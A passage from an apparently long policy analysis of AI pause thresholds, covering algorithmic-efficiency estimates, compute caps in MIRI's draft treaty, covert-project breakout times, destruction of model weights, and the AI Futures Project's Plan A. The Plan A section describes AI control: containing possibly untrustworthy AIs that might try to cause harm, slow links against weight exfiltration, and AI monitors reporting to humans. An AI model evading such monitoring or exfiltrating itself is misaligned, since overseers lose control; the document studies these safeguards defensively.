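A threshold that leaves enough time to catch a violator when a pause begins may leave too little two years later, even if nobody trains a better model in between. Algorithmic progress shortens that time, as researchers keep finding methods and data that give the same capability for less compute. If the threshold caps training compute, developers can legally train increasingly capable models under it, so a violator starts closer to the danger level. If it caps capability, the starting point stays the same, but reaching the danger level takes less compute, so a violator with a hidden stock of chips gets there sooner. Either way, the highest safe threshold falls even if nobody's stock of chips grows.

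### How fast the compute requirement falls

In 2024, Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given capability fell about threefold each year between 2012 and 2023. They looked only at pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Other estimates are similar. In 2025, Dario Amodei guessed that the yearly fall was about fourfold, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold.

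Several newer estimates are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates sixfold by its main method. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) finds 16-fold or almost 60-fold, depending on the averaging method. But *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) still puts the figure at threefold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects these figures and gives a best guess of tenfold.

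| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3-fold | 2 to 40 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main method | 6-fold | 2 to 50 |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |
| Scher, overall view | 20-fold | 2 to 200 |

The ranges are so wide partly because there is little data. Scher picks a benchmark score, finds the models that reached it with less compute than any model before them, and measures how fast the compute needed fell. Only a handful of models qualify at each score, and the yearly reduction ranges from twofold at one score to 30,000-fold at another. The median is 16-fold, and a weighted average gives almost 60-fold. The main method of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* produces steadier numbers, but Scher objects that it estimates the effect of compute from only 12 models,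 all from Meta's Llama series.

The estimates also count different things. Scher's includes post-training, the later stage in which models learn to reason through problems and use tools. For example, a model in the Chinese Qwen series scored higher than one released seven and a half months earlier, with about a tenth of the training compute. A reader of Scher's post replied that reasoning models need less training compute partly because they use more for each answer, and that developers increasingly tune their models to the benchmarks. The reader still thought threefold was too low.

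Scher measures catch-up, meaning how little compute others need to match a capability that somebody has already reached. Catch-up is fast because developers can train a new model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is called distillation. Epoch AI cites an early case in which a distilled model kept 97% of the original's capability using 3% of the compute. For a pause, catch-up rates indicate how soon weaker actors could reach the permitted level by themselves. They probably overstate how fast the compute needed to reach the danger level falls, because if the pause works there is no dangerous model to copy.

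### What a fixed cap permits later

If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g each year, then after t years a training run at a fixed cap can achieve what would have taken g^t times as much compute at the start. The table shows this for a two-year-old cap. The last two columns assume, as a hypothetical example, that training a dangerous model takes 10^27 operations with today's methods and that a hidden cluster performs 10^26 a year, roughly the output of 8,000 H100s running at 40% of full speed. At the start, the cluster would need ten years to train the model.

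| Yearly fall | Two-year-old cap permits what once took | Training time if the run starts after one year | Training time if it starts after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 9 times the cap | 3.3 years | 13 months |
| 6-fold | 36 times the cap | 20 months | 3.3 months |
| 10-fold | 100 times the cap | 12 months | 5 weeks |
| 60-fold | 3,600 times the cap | 2 months | 1 day |

The same effect appears in the earlier example of a covert project with 1/200 of the leading developer's compute. With 24 months for detection and response, the highest safe threshold was 0.73 on the scale from automated engineering (0) to top-expert level (1). If each year of better methods helped the project as much as tripling its chips, the safe threshold would drop to 0.61 after one year and 0.45 after two. If each year helped as much as ten times the chips, the threshold would drop to 0.43 and then to 0.02,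 which is close to automated engineering.

These rates come from an industry growing at full speed, and a pause should slow them. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of the efficiency gains it measures (on a logarithmic scale) to two innovations that help more as training runs get larger. These were the switch to the transformer, the design behind current language models, and a better balance between model size and training data. If most progress is of this kind, freezing compute would also stop much of it. Whitfill and colleagues similarly assume in their forecasts that slower growth in compute slows the improvement of methods.

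But there are signs that methods can improve a lot without larger training runs. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 operations to train. He credited much of the recent improvement to algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese technology news report. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, also expects the dependence on scale to slow progress only slightly, because AI companies probably measure their progress every few months, too short a time for growing compute to inflate the measurements much.

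Anthropic had plenty of compute for experiments, which a paused industry might lack. Still, governments would be unwise to assume that algorithmic progress will stop because training runs have stopped growing. Even if algorithmic efficiency improved only 1.5-fold a year, far below any estimate for the industry, after five years developers could stay under a fixed cap and train models that would have needed 7.6 times as much compute when the cap was set.

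### Slowing the fall, or following it down

The most direct remedy is to restrict the research itself. Barnett thinks some restrictions would probably be necessary if governments wanted to restrain AI for more than a few months. Ideally they would cover only work that raises general capabilities or undermines the compute cap, such as ways to train one model across many small clusters. Governments could track the relevant researchers and interview them regularly. This monitoring may be feasible while few people can advance the frontier, although some could move to countries that don't cooperate. It would be far less effective once AI systems could do the research on hidden chips.

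Inspectors could also require monitored training runs to use only methods that predate the agreement, as MIRI suggests for its draft treaty. They would then not have to judge whether a new technique is dangerous, because any new technique would break the rule. The rule would keep permitted models from improving, but a covert project would ignore it and use the best methods it could invent or steal.

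If better methods spread anyway, regulators have to lower the cap. With methods improving tenfold a year, they would need to halve it about every three and a half months to keep permitted models at the same level of capability. Anthropic has already changed its advice in this direction. It called 10^26 operations a starting point when it supported SB 53, a Californian law that imposes duties on developers of large models, and since June 2026 it has recommended a regulatory threshold of 10^25. By Epoch AI's best guess, that tenfold cut offsets one year of progress.

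A limit on the result of training would need fewer corrections than a limit on compute, because it would still apply if a model reached the same result with less compute. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on pre-training loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text. But as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, pre-training loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. A developer could therefore stay within a loss limit and still build a much better AI researcher.

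Governments may also have to shrink the clusters that people can run without monitoring. Barnett suggests lowering the maximum size, limiting memory, or asking internet providers to look for traffic between clusters training a model together. Each step brings more ordinary computing under control, and eventually the limits cannot be tightened any further. Barnett expects control through compute to become infeasible if a single consumer graphics card can train a catastrophically dangerous model. After about 11 years of threefold progress, or five and a half years of tenfold progress, a card that performs 10^14 useful operations a second could train the dangerous model from the example above in one year. The real date would probably be later, because a consumer card has little memory and many improvements work less well at small scale.

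### A threshold designed to move down

Advocates of a margin want the original agreement to allow the threshold to be lowered later. In their example, the pause permits Model 8, which is 20% more powerful than Model 7, while the best open-weight model is only as good as Model 5. Then someone leaks a method that makes training 20% more efficient. They think the authority in charge of the pause should strongly consider ordering Model 8 destroyed and falling back to Model 7. If a rogue actor instead released an open-weight model above the threshold, the authority would cut the number of chips that anyone may hold.

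The advocates call this a toy example, and its numbers do not translate directly into policy. Because a 20% gain in efficiency is not a 20% gain in capability, it would lower the highest safe threshold in the covert project example only from 0.73 to 0.71. Giving up a whole generation of models for one such leak may therefore be excessive. But an industry improving tenfold a year makes a 20% gain about once a month, so if research restrictions leak steadily, the authority will eventually have to order a large step down. Cutting the permitted number of chips would be less painful, but it would not affect chips that a covert project has already hidden.

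States have good reasons to refuse such a clause. A downward revision would take away models that companies have paid for and customers rely on, whereas a freeze only forbids models that don't exist yet. Barnett expects dependence on AI to grow as it spreads through the economy, the armed forces and daily life, which would make each revision harder to accept. The country whose company owns Model 8 would also lose its lead, while a rival without such a model would lose nothing and might even leak a method on purpose. Researchers who found an efficient technique would have a reason to keep it secret.

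An agreement could reduce these problems by defining in advance what triggers a revision and how large it should be, or it could avoid most revisions by starting with a lower threshold. If methods leaked at a rate of 1.5-fold a year, a government in the running example could set the threshold at 0.73 and lower it to 0.48 over five years, or set it at 0.48 from the start. Starting high gives people better AI in the early years, but the pause then depends on governments agreeing to give up models repeatedly, rather than only once during the initial negotiations.

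### Whether existing models are already too capable

A threshold based on breakout time may lie below models already in use. The advocates of a margin reached this conclusion in September 2026. They want a breakout time of at least two to three years, but thought AI could be only one to two years from improving itself without human help. They thought a pause that permitted GPT-6 could work, but with little room for error. Their tentative view, which they called a gut instinct, was that governments should ensure the destruction of the weights (the trained parameters) of at least GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1.

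MIRI took a milder view in November 2025. It judged that frontier models were not yet dangerous in the relevant sense, but proposed a compute cap well below what those models had needed because nobody knew how much compute a dangerous model would take. The two positions are compatible, because MIRI was judging the models themselves, not how long someone would need to build a dangerous successor. The advocates are also worried about newer, stronger models than the ones MIRI judged.

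Evidence since then has made the advocates' concern more plausible. METR found that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled, and Lorica notes that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain this. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. The threshold requires overall progress to be twice as fast as before AI contributed much, with AI as the plausible cause. Cotra reads METR's report as showing that Anthropic has already crossed it.

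Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimate that AI alone now speeds up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. They had given this less than a 4% chance even in the most aggressive version of their forecasting model. They now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, meaning roughly that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They put the chance of AI at top-expert level before 2028 at 35 to 65%.

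The size of the acceleration remains uncertain. Lorica reports that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks. Lifland and colleagues also rely heavily on METR's report, so their forecast does not independently confirm it.

These forecasts describe a leading company using all its chips, and a covert project would be slower. Suppose a leading developer would need 12 months to get from today's best models to the danger level. By Gan's equation, with constant compute, a rogue actor would need two years with a quarter of that developer's compute and three years with a ninth. With a thirtieth, the share the AI Futures Project expects a covert project to have, it would need five and a half years. Governments could then keep today's models and still have the breakout time the advocates want, provided they could stop anyone from secretly gathering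 more than a ninth of a leading developer's compute.

That conclusion assumes that a leading developer is 12 months from the danger level. If the danger level is AI that can automate AI research, a leading developer might be only six months away, and the project with a thirtieth of the compute would need 33 months instead of five and a half years. A state that took over its own companies' data centres would need only six months. So today's models may be below the safe threshold if governments can find nearly all chips. If chips remain as loosely controlled as they are now, today's models are probably above it, and a safe pause would require giving them up.

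Barnett's proposed regime would let people keep running existing models on the grounds that they are not catastrophically dangerous. But Barnett's definition of "catastrophically dangerous" includes models that can substantially help to develop a dangerous one, and the strongest models of late 2026 may already be able to do that.

### Why governments can only go back so far

Even if the strongest models were destroyed, any rogue actor could still download the best open-weight model and start from there, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. The advocates estimated in September 2026 that the best open-weight models were only six to eight months behind the leading closed ones.

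Destroying all the closed models above that minimum would therefore set a rogue actor back by at most six to eight months of a leading developer's progress. A covert project with a ninth of the leader's compute would take about three times as long, or 18 to 24 months, to recover that progress. This is probably an overestimate, since the project would know that the lost capabilities are possible and might know most of the methods. A small group that never had access to the closed models would lose little except the chance to steal them or train on their outputs.

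The minimum also rises whenever someone releases a better open-weight model. Governments should therefore prioritize preventing new releases over destroying old models. Prevention takes fewer resources, and governments can check whether a company has published a model. They may also have to restrict access to closed models, because developers can distill them to bring open-weight models closer to the frontier without obtaining the closed models' weights.

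Nobody can verify that a closed model has been deleted. Barnett points out that even tamper-proof records of every copy would not prove deletion, because someone could extract the weights by measuring physical signals from the hardware. The developer would be best placed to do this. Someone might also have stolen the model before monitoring began. A country that destroyed its best models would have to trust that its rival had done the same, and would fall behind if the rival had not.

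However, a secret copy is less useful without many chips. A few chips can run one copy, but running thousands of AI researchers at once would require a large cluster. Destroying the official copies would also stop legitimate companies from using them openly for research. So even if governments couldn't verify that every copy had been destroyed, destruction could still slow a rogue actor if they controlled chips well enough to keep any surviving copies from running at scale.

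The rogue actor could also train a replacement. If most of the Claude models of 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, the hidden cluster of about 8,000 H100s in the earlier example could repeat any of those runs within a year, given Anthropic's methods and data. After another year of tenfold progress, it would need about five weeks. In a forum post, *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) calls the disclosure bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring compute. A reply points out that McCandlish was speaking of most models, so the strongest, such as Mythos and Fable, may have taken more. Those are the models the advocates most want destroyed, and they may be the hardest to rebuild.

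### How long the choice stays open

Barnett lists 15 developments that could cost governments the ability to restrain AI, and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

| How hard to reverse | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Further algorithmic progress; new kinds of AI, or models that gain capability by running for longer; developing a catastrophically dangerous model; releasing one; releasing AI that can survive without human help |
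| Difficult | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chip production; training across scattered clusters; failed research restrictions; dependence on AI and public support for it; geopolitical changes |
| Reversible | Ways to defeat the monitoring of chips; the influence of AI companies; states' refusal to allow inspections; weak deterrence and enforcement |

Most of the current obstacles to agreement between governments are in the bottom row. A government that refuses inspections can change its mind, but it cannot make researchers forget a method or recall a model from the internet. Governments that wait for better political conditions therefore accept technical losses that those conditions will not reverse.

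Barnett argues that nobody can give a date for when it will be too late. Governments do not know how many untracked chips are too many, for example. They might recognise a point of no return only after passing it, so Barnett recommends acting early. Governments could start by tracking chips, building location checks into new ones, and encouraging small customers to rent computing power instead of buying hardware, all without deciding now which models to give up.

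The forecasts and the open-weight lag suggest a rough deadline for that decision. If a company builds a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, and others keep releasing open-weight models six to eight months behind, anyone could download a comparable system by some time in 2028. Both assumptions could be wrong, and a much stronger model might be harder to match. But after such a release, every rogue actor would start with an automated AI researcher. Lowering the threshold could no longer restore the breakout time, and governments would have to rely on controlling chips.

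## A low cap on training compute

The fullest proposal for a pause threshold well below today's frontier is MIRI's draft treaty of November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would limit how much compute developers may use for training and how many chips anyone may run without inspectors.

| Activity | Limit | Rule above the limit |
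|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | 10^22 FLOP | The developer must report its code and data in advance, get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and use only approved methods |
| Training a new model | 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement | 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Running a cluster of AI chips | 16 H100-equivalents | The owner must keep the chips in a declared facility that inspectors monitor |

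Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft (2026), a cluster at a well-funded university laboratory is about this size. An owner could not avoid the limit by dividing a large cluster on paper, because chips would count as one cluster if they shared a site, had a fast connection between them or worked on the same task. Countries would have 120 days to bring every cluster above the limit into a declared facility.

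The cap applies only to new training, so people could keep running existing models, including the 50 to 100 trained with more than 10^24 operations by mid-2025. Governments cannot recall the open-weight models among these, so the 10^23 limit is meant to stop anyone from improving them much. This limit is fairly strict. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10^24 operations to train its V3 model, and MIRI puts the total for R1, a reasoning model that DeepSeek built from V3, at about 4 × 10^24. These rough figures suggest that turning V3 into R1 took several times as much compute as the draft would allow.

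### Why MIRI set the cap so low

MIRI explains in a separate post that it chose its numbers mainly because nobody knows how much compute it would take to train superintelligence, an automated AI researcher or any other dangerous system. Developers can use training compute to predict how well a model will predict text, but not what the model will be able to do. These predictions also assume fixed methods and data, but both are improving quickly. MIRI therefore describes its cap as a gamble that 10^24 operations are too few to train superintelligence with the methods available when the agreement starts.

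Those methods will have improved by the time an agreement takes effect, which MIRI expected to be one or two years after it wrote the draft. The low cap leaves some room for this improvement, but about a year has passed without an agreement, so much of that room is gone.

MIRI also thought existing models might be close to some dangers. AI companies had begun to say they could not rule out their models giving novices substantial help with biological or chemical weapons. OpenAI planned to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and some forecasters now expect one in 2027. MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the right response is to brake hard.

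These reasons support a low cap, but they do not show that 10^24 operations is a better choice than 10^23 or 10^25. MIRI calls its numbers best guesses. By 2025, developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 operations, and MIRI did not yet consider even the frontier models dangerous. With the methods of 2025, a cap of 10^25 would probably have been safe in itself. Whether to set the cap at 10^24 depends on how much margin to leave for better methods and for dangers that tests have missed.

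### What the cap does for breakout time

MIRI argues for a low cap mainly because the danger level is uncertain. It does not derive the cap from a breakout time, or compare that time with how long detection and response would take. Suppose researchers showed that training a dangerous model would take at least 10^28 operations. By MIRI's reasoning, governments could then raise the cap a great deal, but a government worried about breakout would first ask how quickly a covert project could get from the higher cap to 10^28.

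A low cap also adds little breakout time compared with a higher one. Suppose training a dangerous model takes 10^27 operations, and a rogue actor continues training the best model the cap permits. Under a cap of 10^24, the actor has 99.9% of the computation left to do. Under a cap of 10^26, it has 90% left. Lowering the cap a hundredfold therefore adds only about 11% to the remaining computation. In uranium enrichment, by contrast, most of the work comes at the beginning.

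A lower cap could still slow a rogue actor by denying it AI that is good at research. But MIRI's draft leaves existing models in use, and some of them are much stronger than anything developers could train under the cap. A rogue actor would therefore start from the best pre-agreement model it can get. Most of the breakout time has to come from the limits on chips, further training of old models, and research.

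The cap is more useful against accidents than against breakout. If nobody knows where the danger level is, a developer that obeys a high cap might still train a dangerous model, and finding covert projects quickly would not prevent this. Other parts of the draft deal with breakout more directly. Keeping chips in declared facilities makes them easier to watch and disable, and the United States and China could jointly limit chip production so that no country builds up the capacity for a quick breakout. A country would have to give 12 months' notice before leaving the agreement.

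### How long an unregistered cluster would need

The limit of 16 chips is meant to make it impractical to break the training cap in secret. The time a cluster needs is

time = C / (n × s × u)

Here C is the number of operations in the training run, n is the number of chips, s is the top speed of one chip, and u is the fraction of that speed the chips reach in practice. An H100 can perform 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second in the 16-bit number format that the draft uses as its standard. At top speed, sixteen H100s would need about a week for 10^22 operations, 73 days for 10^23 and 730 days for 10^24.

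Real training runs are slower because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. MIRI gets the same times by assuming that the chips run at half their top speed in an 8-bit format, which is twice as fast as the 16-bit format. It calls this assumption realistic but optimistic. At 40% of the 16-bit top speed, 10^24 operations take five years instead of two.

The time shrinks in proportion to the size of the cluster. The table assumes 40% of top speed and no improvement in methods.

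| Unregistered H100-equivalents | Time for 10^23 FLOP | Time for 10^24 FLOP | Time for 10^25 FLOP | Time for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 6 months | 5 years | 50 years | 500 years |
| 100 | 29 days | 10 months | 8 years | 80 years |
| 1,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 10 months | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | 10 months |
| 100,000 | 42 minutes | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days |

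MIRI thinks clusters of 100,000 chips are easy to find and clusters of 10,000 are probably fairly easy too. It is unsure about clusters of 1,000 and expects those of fewer than 100 to be difficult to find. A hidden cluster of 1,000 chips could exceed the cap of 10^24 operations within a month. The resulting model would probably still be weaker than the best ones anyone can download, so the violation would be serious but not yet catastrophic. The same cluster would need eight years to perform 10^26 operations.

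If training methods became ten times more efficient over a year, that cluster could then take ten months to train a model that matches today's 10^26 FLOP models. MIRI's limit on chips therefore depends on its restrictions on research.

The table also shows what size of hidden cluster inspectors must be able to find. If detection and response together take two years, a cluster of 1,000 chips could perform about 2.5 × 10^25 operations in that time, and one of 10,000 could perform 2.5 × 10^26. Governments have a positive margin only if training a dangerous model takes more operations than the largest cluster they might miss could perform before it is stopped. This condition is the same whether the cap on legal training is 10^24 or 10^25 operations.

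The draft puts no upper limit on the size of a declared data centre, so a government could expel the inspectors from one with 100,000 chips and perform 10^26 operations in a month. Everyone would know about the violation almost at once but have very little time to respond. For open violations like this, MIRI relies on sanctions and, if those fail, on cyberattacks or military force.

### Legal thresholds and an earlier draft treaty

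MIRI's cap is a tenth of the threshold in the EU AI Act and a hundredth of the one in California's SB 53, but neither law bans training above its threshold. Under the European act, a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" (European Commission, *Article 51*). Its developer must notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report incidents (European Commission, *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*). Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them or keep them off the European market, and fine developers up to 3% of their global turnover (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

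SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. It requires safety frameworks and incident reports. Developers must report an incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat, according to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill. The National Law Review explains that the heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

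Reporting thresholds like those in the European and Californian laws can be fairly high because their main purpose is to identify the developers that regulators should watch. They do not show that legislators consider training below them safe. A ban has to apply below the danger level, wherever that may be. The closest equivalent to these laws in MIRI's draft is its requirement to report training above 10^22 operations, a thousandth of the European threshold and a ten-thousandth of the Californian one.

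*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023) proposed a ban at 10^24 operations before MIRI did, with regulation starting at 10^21 and a yearly review of the cap. By the estimate of threefold yearly progress, a developer could do with 10^24 operations in late 2025 what would have taken about 9 × 10^24 in late 2023, so MIRI's cap is effectively looser.

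Miotti's draft would also ban people from possessing or using models above the cap. This fits the breakout argument better, because it would take away the stronger models that MIRI would leave in use. Governments might have been able to enforce such a ban in 2023, when few of these models existed, but many now have open weights and can't be recalled.

Miotti later moved to a much higher cap, in a 2025 proposal with colleagues that Koopmanschap and Barten list. It bans training only above 10^27 operations, but it also prohibits clusters faster than 10^19 operations a second, roughly the top speed of 10,000 H100s. A cluster at that limit would need more than three years to reach the cap, so a government that seized a legal data centre could not reach it quickly. MIRI's draft has a lower training cap but protects less against a government that seizes a data centre.

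### Objections to the low cap

Inspectors may be unable to find clusters as small as MIRI's draft requires. Koopmanschap and Barten note that even 100 H100-equivalents fit in a 12-metre container, and MIRI concedes that a limit of 16 "probably isn't reliably monitorable". MIRI counters that a two-year training run would be unprecedentedly long and that someone might notice it. The draft also relies on whistleblowers and on reasonable efforts to track chip sales. MIRI says the limit might even have to fall to eight chips. According to an earlier version of the draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calls that number clearly safe.

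A single cluster of 16 chips poses little threat because it would need 50 years to perform 10^25 operations. The greater risk is that a rogue actor combines many of them. Five hundred such clusters would contain 8,000 chips, cost about $250 million at 2025 prices, and could perform 10^26 operations in a year if they worked together efficiently. The draft prohibits this and restricts research on training across separate sites. It also limits the memory of unmonitored clusters to make such training harder. But Barnett, who co-wrote the draft, points out that AI companies and smaller groups are still publishing research on how to do it. A rogue actor could use more of these methods the longer governments wait.

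A reader of MIRI's post raised the more basic objection that 10^20 operations might be enough to build superintelligence. A single H100 could perform that many in little more than a day. Nobody could enforce a limit that low, so the reader argued that governments need a plan that does not depend on enforcing it. Barnett accepts that a compute cap works only if training advanced models requires large, monitored clusters and the models that developers can train below the cap are not dangerous. MIRI's draft similarly concedes that the agreement would fail if someone found a way to build superintelligence with far less compute, so it restricts research that might lead to such a method.

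There is little sign that 10^20 operations are close to enough to train a dangerous model today. MIRI notes that models trained with a hundred times as much compute have so far appeared harmless. If training a dangerous model now takes 10^27 operations, methods would have to improve tenfold a year for seven years to bring that down to 10^20. Research restrictions could delay this, but they are harder to enforce than limits on chips. If they failed, a higher cap would fail too, so the risk of improving methods is a reason to develop other defences, not to permit larger training runs.

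The cap is also far from what governments now support. Another reader of the post warned that regulators would object to banning models that existing laws do not count as frontier models, and suspected that legislators had chosen their thresholds for political feasibility rather than safety. MIRI replied that it had concentrated on safety and hoped its reasoning would help regulators set thresholds. The United States would have to lead MIRI's proposed agreement together with China, but *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in October 2026 it still opposed international AI regulation. The European Union was backing a proposal by Finland and Norway, signed by 20 other countries, for an international body to monitor AI safety. That proposal is much more modest than a ban on training.

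MIRI answers that political will often appears suddenly, because of a crisis or public pressure. It suggests the United States and China could start by tracking their own chips and promising not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure. They could then notify each other of large training runs and test ways of verifying limits before agreeing to any.

This gradual approach is more realistic, but it takes time, and a fixed cap allows more capable models as training methods improve during negotiations. If an agreement came two years later than MIRI assumed and training methods became ten times more efficient each year, the cap would have to be 10^22 operations to allow only the models MIRI had in mind. A cluster of 16 H100s can perform that many in one to three weeks, so the limit on unregistered chips would no longer stop anyone from breaking the cap.

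## A pause at the level of top human experts

Plan A, the proposal in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026), sets a much higher pause threshold than MIRI's draft treaty. Developers would keep improving AI until it matched the best human experts in every field, then stop. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the authors think nobody can prevent superintelligence altogether, but governments can delay it until the world is ready.

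The plan is a year-by-year scenario, offered as a recommendation and not a prediction. In 2029 the United States and China agree to avoid a race. They declare their chips and stop all new training while they set up inspections. Training resumes in the early 2030s under a ceiling on capability, which both governments raise at the same time and at the same rate. In about 2035 AI reaches top-expert level, and the governments stop raising the ceiling. By then AI has taken over most work. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who published an interview with the co-author Daniel Kokotajlo, report that only 8% of Americans in the scenario still have jobs by 2036–37. The pause ends in 2040, once researchers know how to make stronger AI trustworthy, but it can continue if they don't. Without the agreement, companies in the scenario would have built superintelligence in 2030.

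### Why the authors would pause so late

Plan A sets the threshold at the highest level where its authors think people could still contain an AI that might not be trustworthy. The plan relies on "control", which means guarding AIs so closely that they could do little harm even if they tried. In the data centres that *Introducing Plan A* describes, the outside connections are so slow that copying a model out would take decades, and guards search people for storage devices. AIs from other companies and countries watch everything the models do and report anything suspicious to humans. The authors don't expect these measures to contain a superintelligence. *A short summary of AI 2040* forecasts that a company racing at full speed would get from top-expert AI to superintelligence in two months.

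They would not stop much earlier because they expect any agreement to last only a limited time. The START treaties on American and Russian nuclear weapons lasted about three decades. During a pause, covert projects would continue, and better chips and methods would keep making dangerous AI cheaper to train. The plan is therefore to use the available time, mainly by having top-expert AIs work on making superintelligence safe.

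This reasoning is about containment rather than breakout time. An AI at top-expert level could probably build a dangerous successor, so a rogue actor with a copy would already be at the danger level. Plan A can work only if rogue actors cannot copy the permitted models or use them unobserved. Without that access, they would have to start from whatever older models and published methods they could get.

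### How the plan would hold a rogue actor back

Most of the protection comes from controlling chips. The few companies that design and make AI chips would deliver new ones only to licensed buyers, and both countries would audit the data centres that hold them. Kokotajlo estimates that the monitoring hardware would initially cost several billion dollars and would add 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre.

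People around the world could use the permitted models, but companies would keep the weights secret and monitors would look for requests that amount to AI research. The proposal advises against open weights because a covert project could use them to start rapid self-improvement. Anyone can also strip the safeguards from an open model, which might then help terrorists design a biological weapon.

The governments would also steer companies towards improving AI through larger training runs instead of better methods. A covert project could learn a company's latest training methods from a single leaked document, but it would still lack the chips to repeat the training, since people can count and guard chips. Extra compute would also let companies choose safer but less efficient designs, such as models that reason in text humans can read.

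This policy requires many new data centres, which would be dangerous if a government used them to break the agreement. China would build its new ones in Canada, within easy reach of American forces, and the United States would build its new ones in Mongolia, within reach of China's. If the agreement collapsed, each country would destroy its own chips abroad before its rival could seize them. The chips would also need regular encrypted permission from the rival to keep running. Each country would keep a smaller reserve, so that after a collapse both would return to roughly the balance of computing power they had before the deal. The proposal's term for this is "mutually assured compute destruction". It resembles the deterrence by sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues proposed, but the parties would agree on it in advance.

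### What research transparency gives away

Plan A would also make companies publish almost everything about how they train AI. *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* lists architectures, training methods and alignment techniques as things to publish, while customers' conversations would stay private. The goal is to let outsiders check whether training is safe and see what values a company gives its AIs. *Total research transparency would be nice*, by an employee of METR, supports the idea and describes outside auditing as a more limited substitute.

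Transparency might slow research too, because a company gains less from a new method if competitors can copy it immediately. But one reader of the scenario objected that researchers like to publish, so openness might attract talent and speed up progress. The co-author Romeo Dean has accepted that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulation.

The drawback is that a covert project can read the same publications. One co-author estimated how much AI progress would leak under three policies.

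| Policy | Progress in methods and data that leaks | Model weights kept secure | All progress that covert projects could use | Safety-relevant information that reaches the wider world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full transparency | 67% | 90% | 38% | 90% |
| Filtered transparency | 47% | 99% | 24% | 40% |
| Strict secrecy | 14% | 99.9% | 7% | 0% |

With filtered transparency, selected auditors and researchers would work in isolation and send out redacted reports. With strict secrecy, they would send out only an occasional yes-or-no signal.

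The co-author assumes that half of all progress comes from methods and data and half from training compute, whose benefits a thief gets by stealing the weights. Under full transparency, half of 67% plus half of 10% gives the 38%. (The original table labels the 67%, 47% and 14% as the shares "defended", but the totals make sense only if they are the shares that leak.)

Leaks on this scale could shorten breakout time considerably. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a leading developer needs 18 months to get from automated engineering to top-expert level, and that a covert project has a thirtieth of its compute. The project would need about 99 months without leaks, according to Gan's equation with constant compute. If leaks carried it 7% of the way, it would need 82 months. It would need 52 months at 24% and 35 months at 38%. Full transparency, the 38% case, would remove almost two-thirds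 of the breakout time because progress is slowest in the early part of the range.

Even 35 months would be enough if detection and response took 24 months. The estimate is also somewhat pessimistic because it assumes the project gets all the leaked progress at the start, whereas in the scenario that progress would arrive over several years.

### Why one year's work might take ten

One reader in a discussion hosted by the AI Futures Project asked why the Chinese covert project in the scenario is so slow. The leading companies are about a year from superintelligence when the agreement takes effect, but the covert project needs more than ten years to get there, even though it can read everyone else's research.

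According to the paper, it has too few chips, with only about a thirtieth of the compute the leading companies had before the deal.

Whether this explains a ten-year delay depends on how much a shortage of chips slows research. Under Gan's square-root rule, a project with a thirtieth of the compute would take about five and a half years to do a year's work. The authors assume a stronger effect. According to Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, they estimate that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, about five times as fast. Under that estimate, a year's work would take the project about 11 years, which matches the ten-year delay. The delay is therefore plausible, but about half of it depends on how compute affects research speed, which nobody has measured well.

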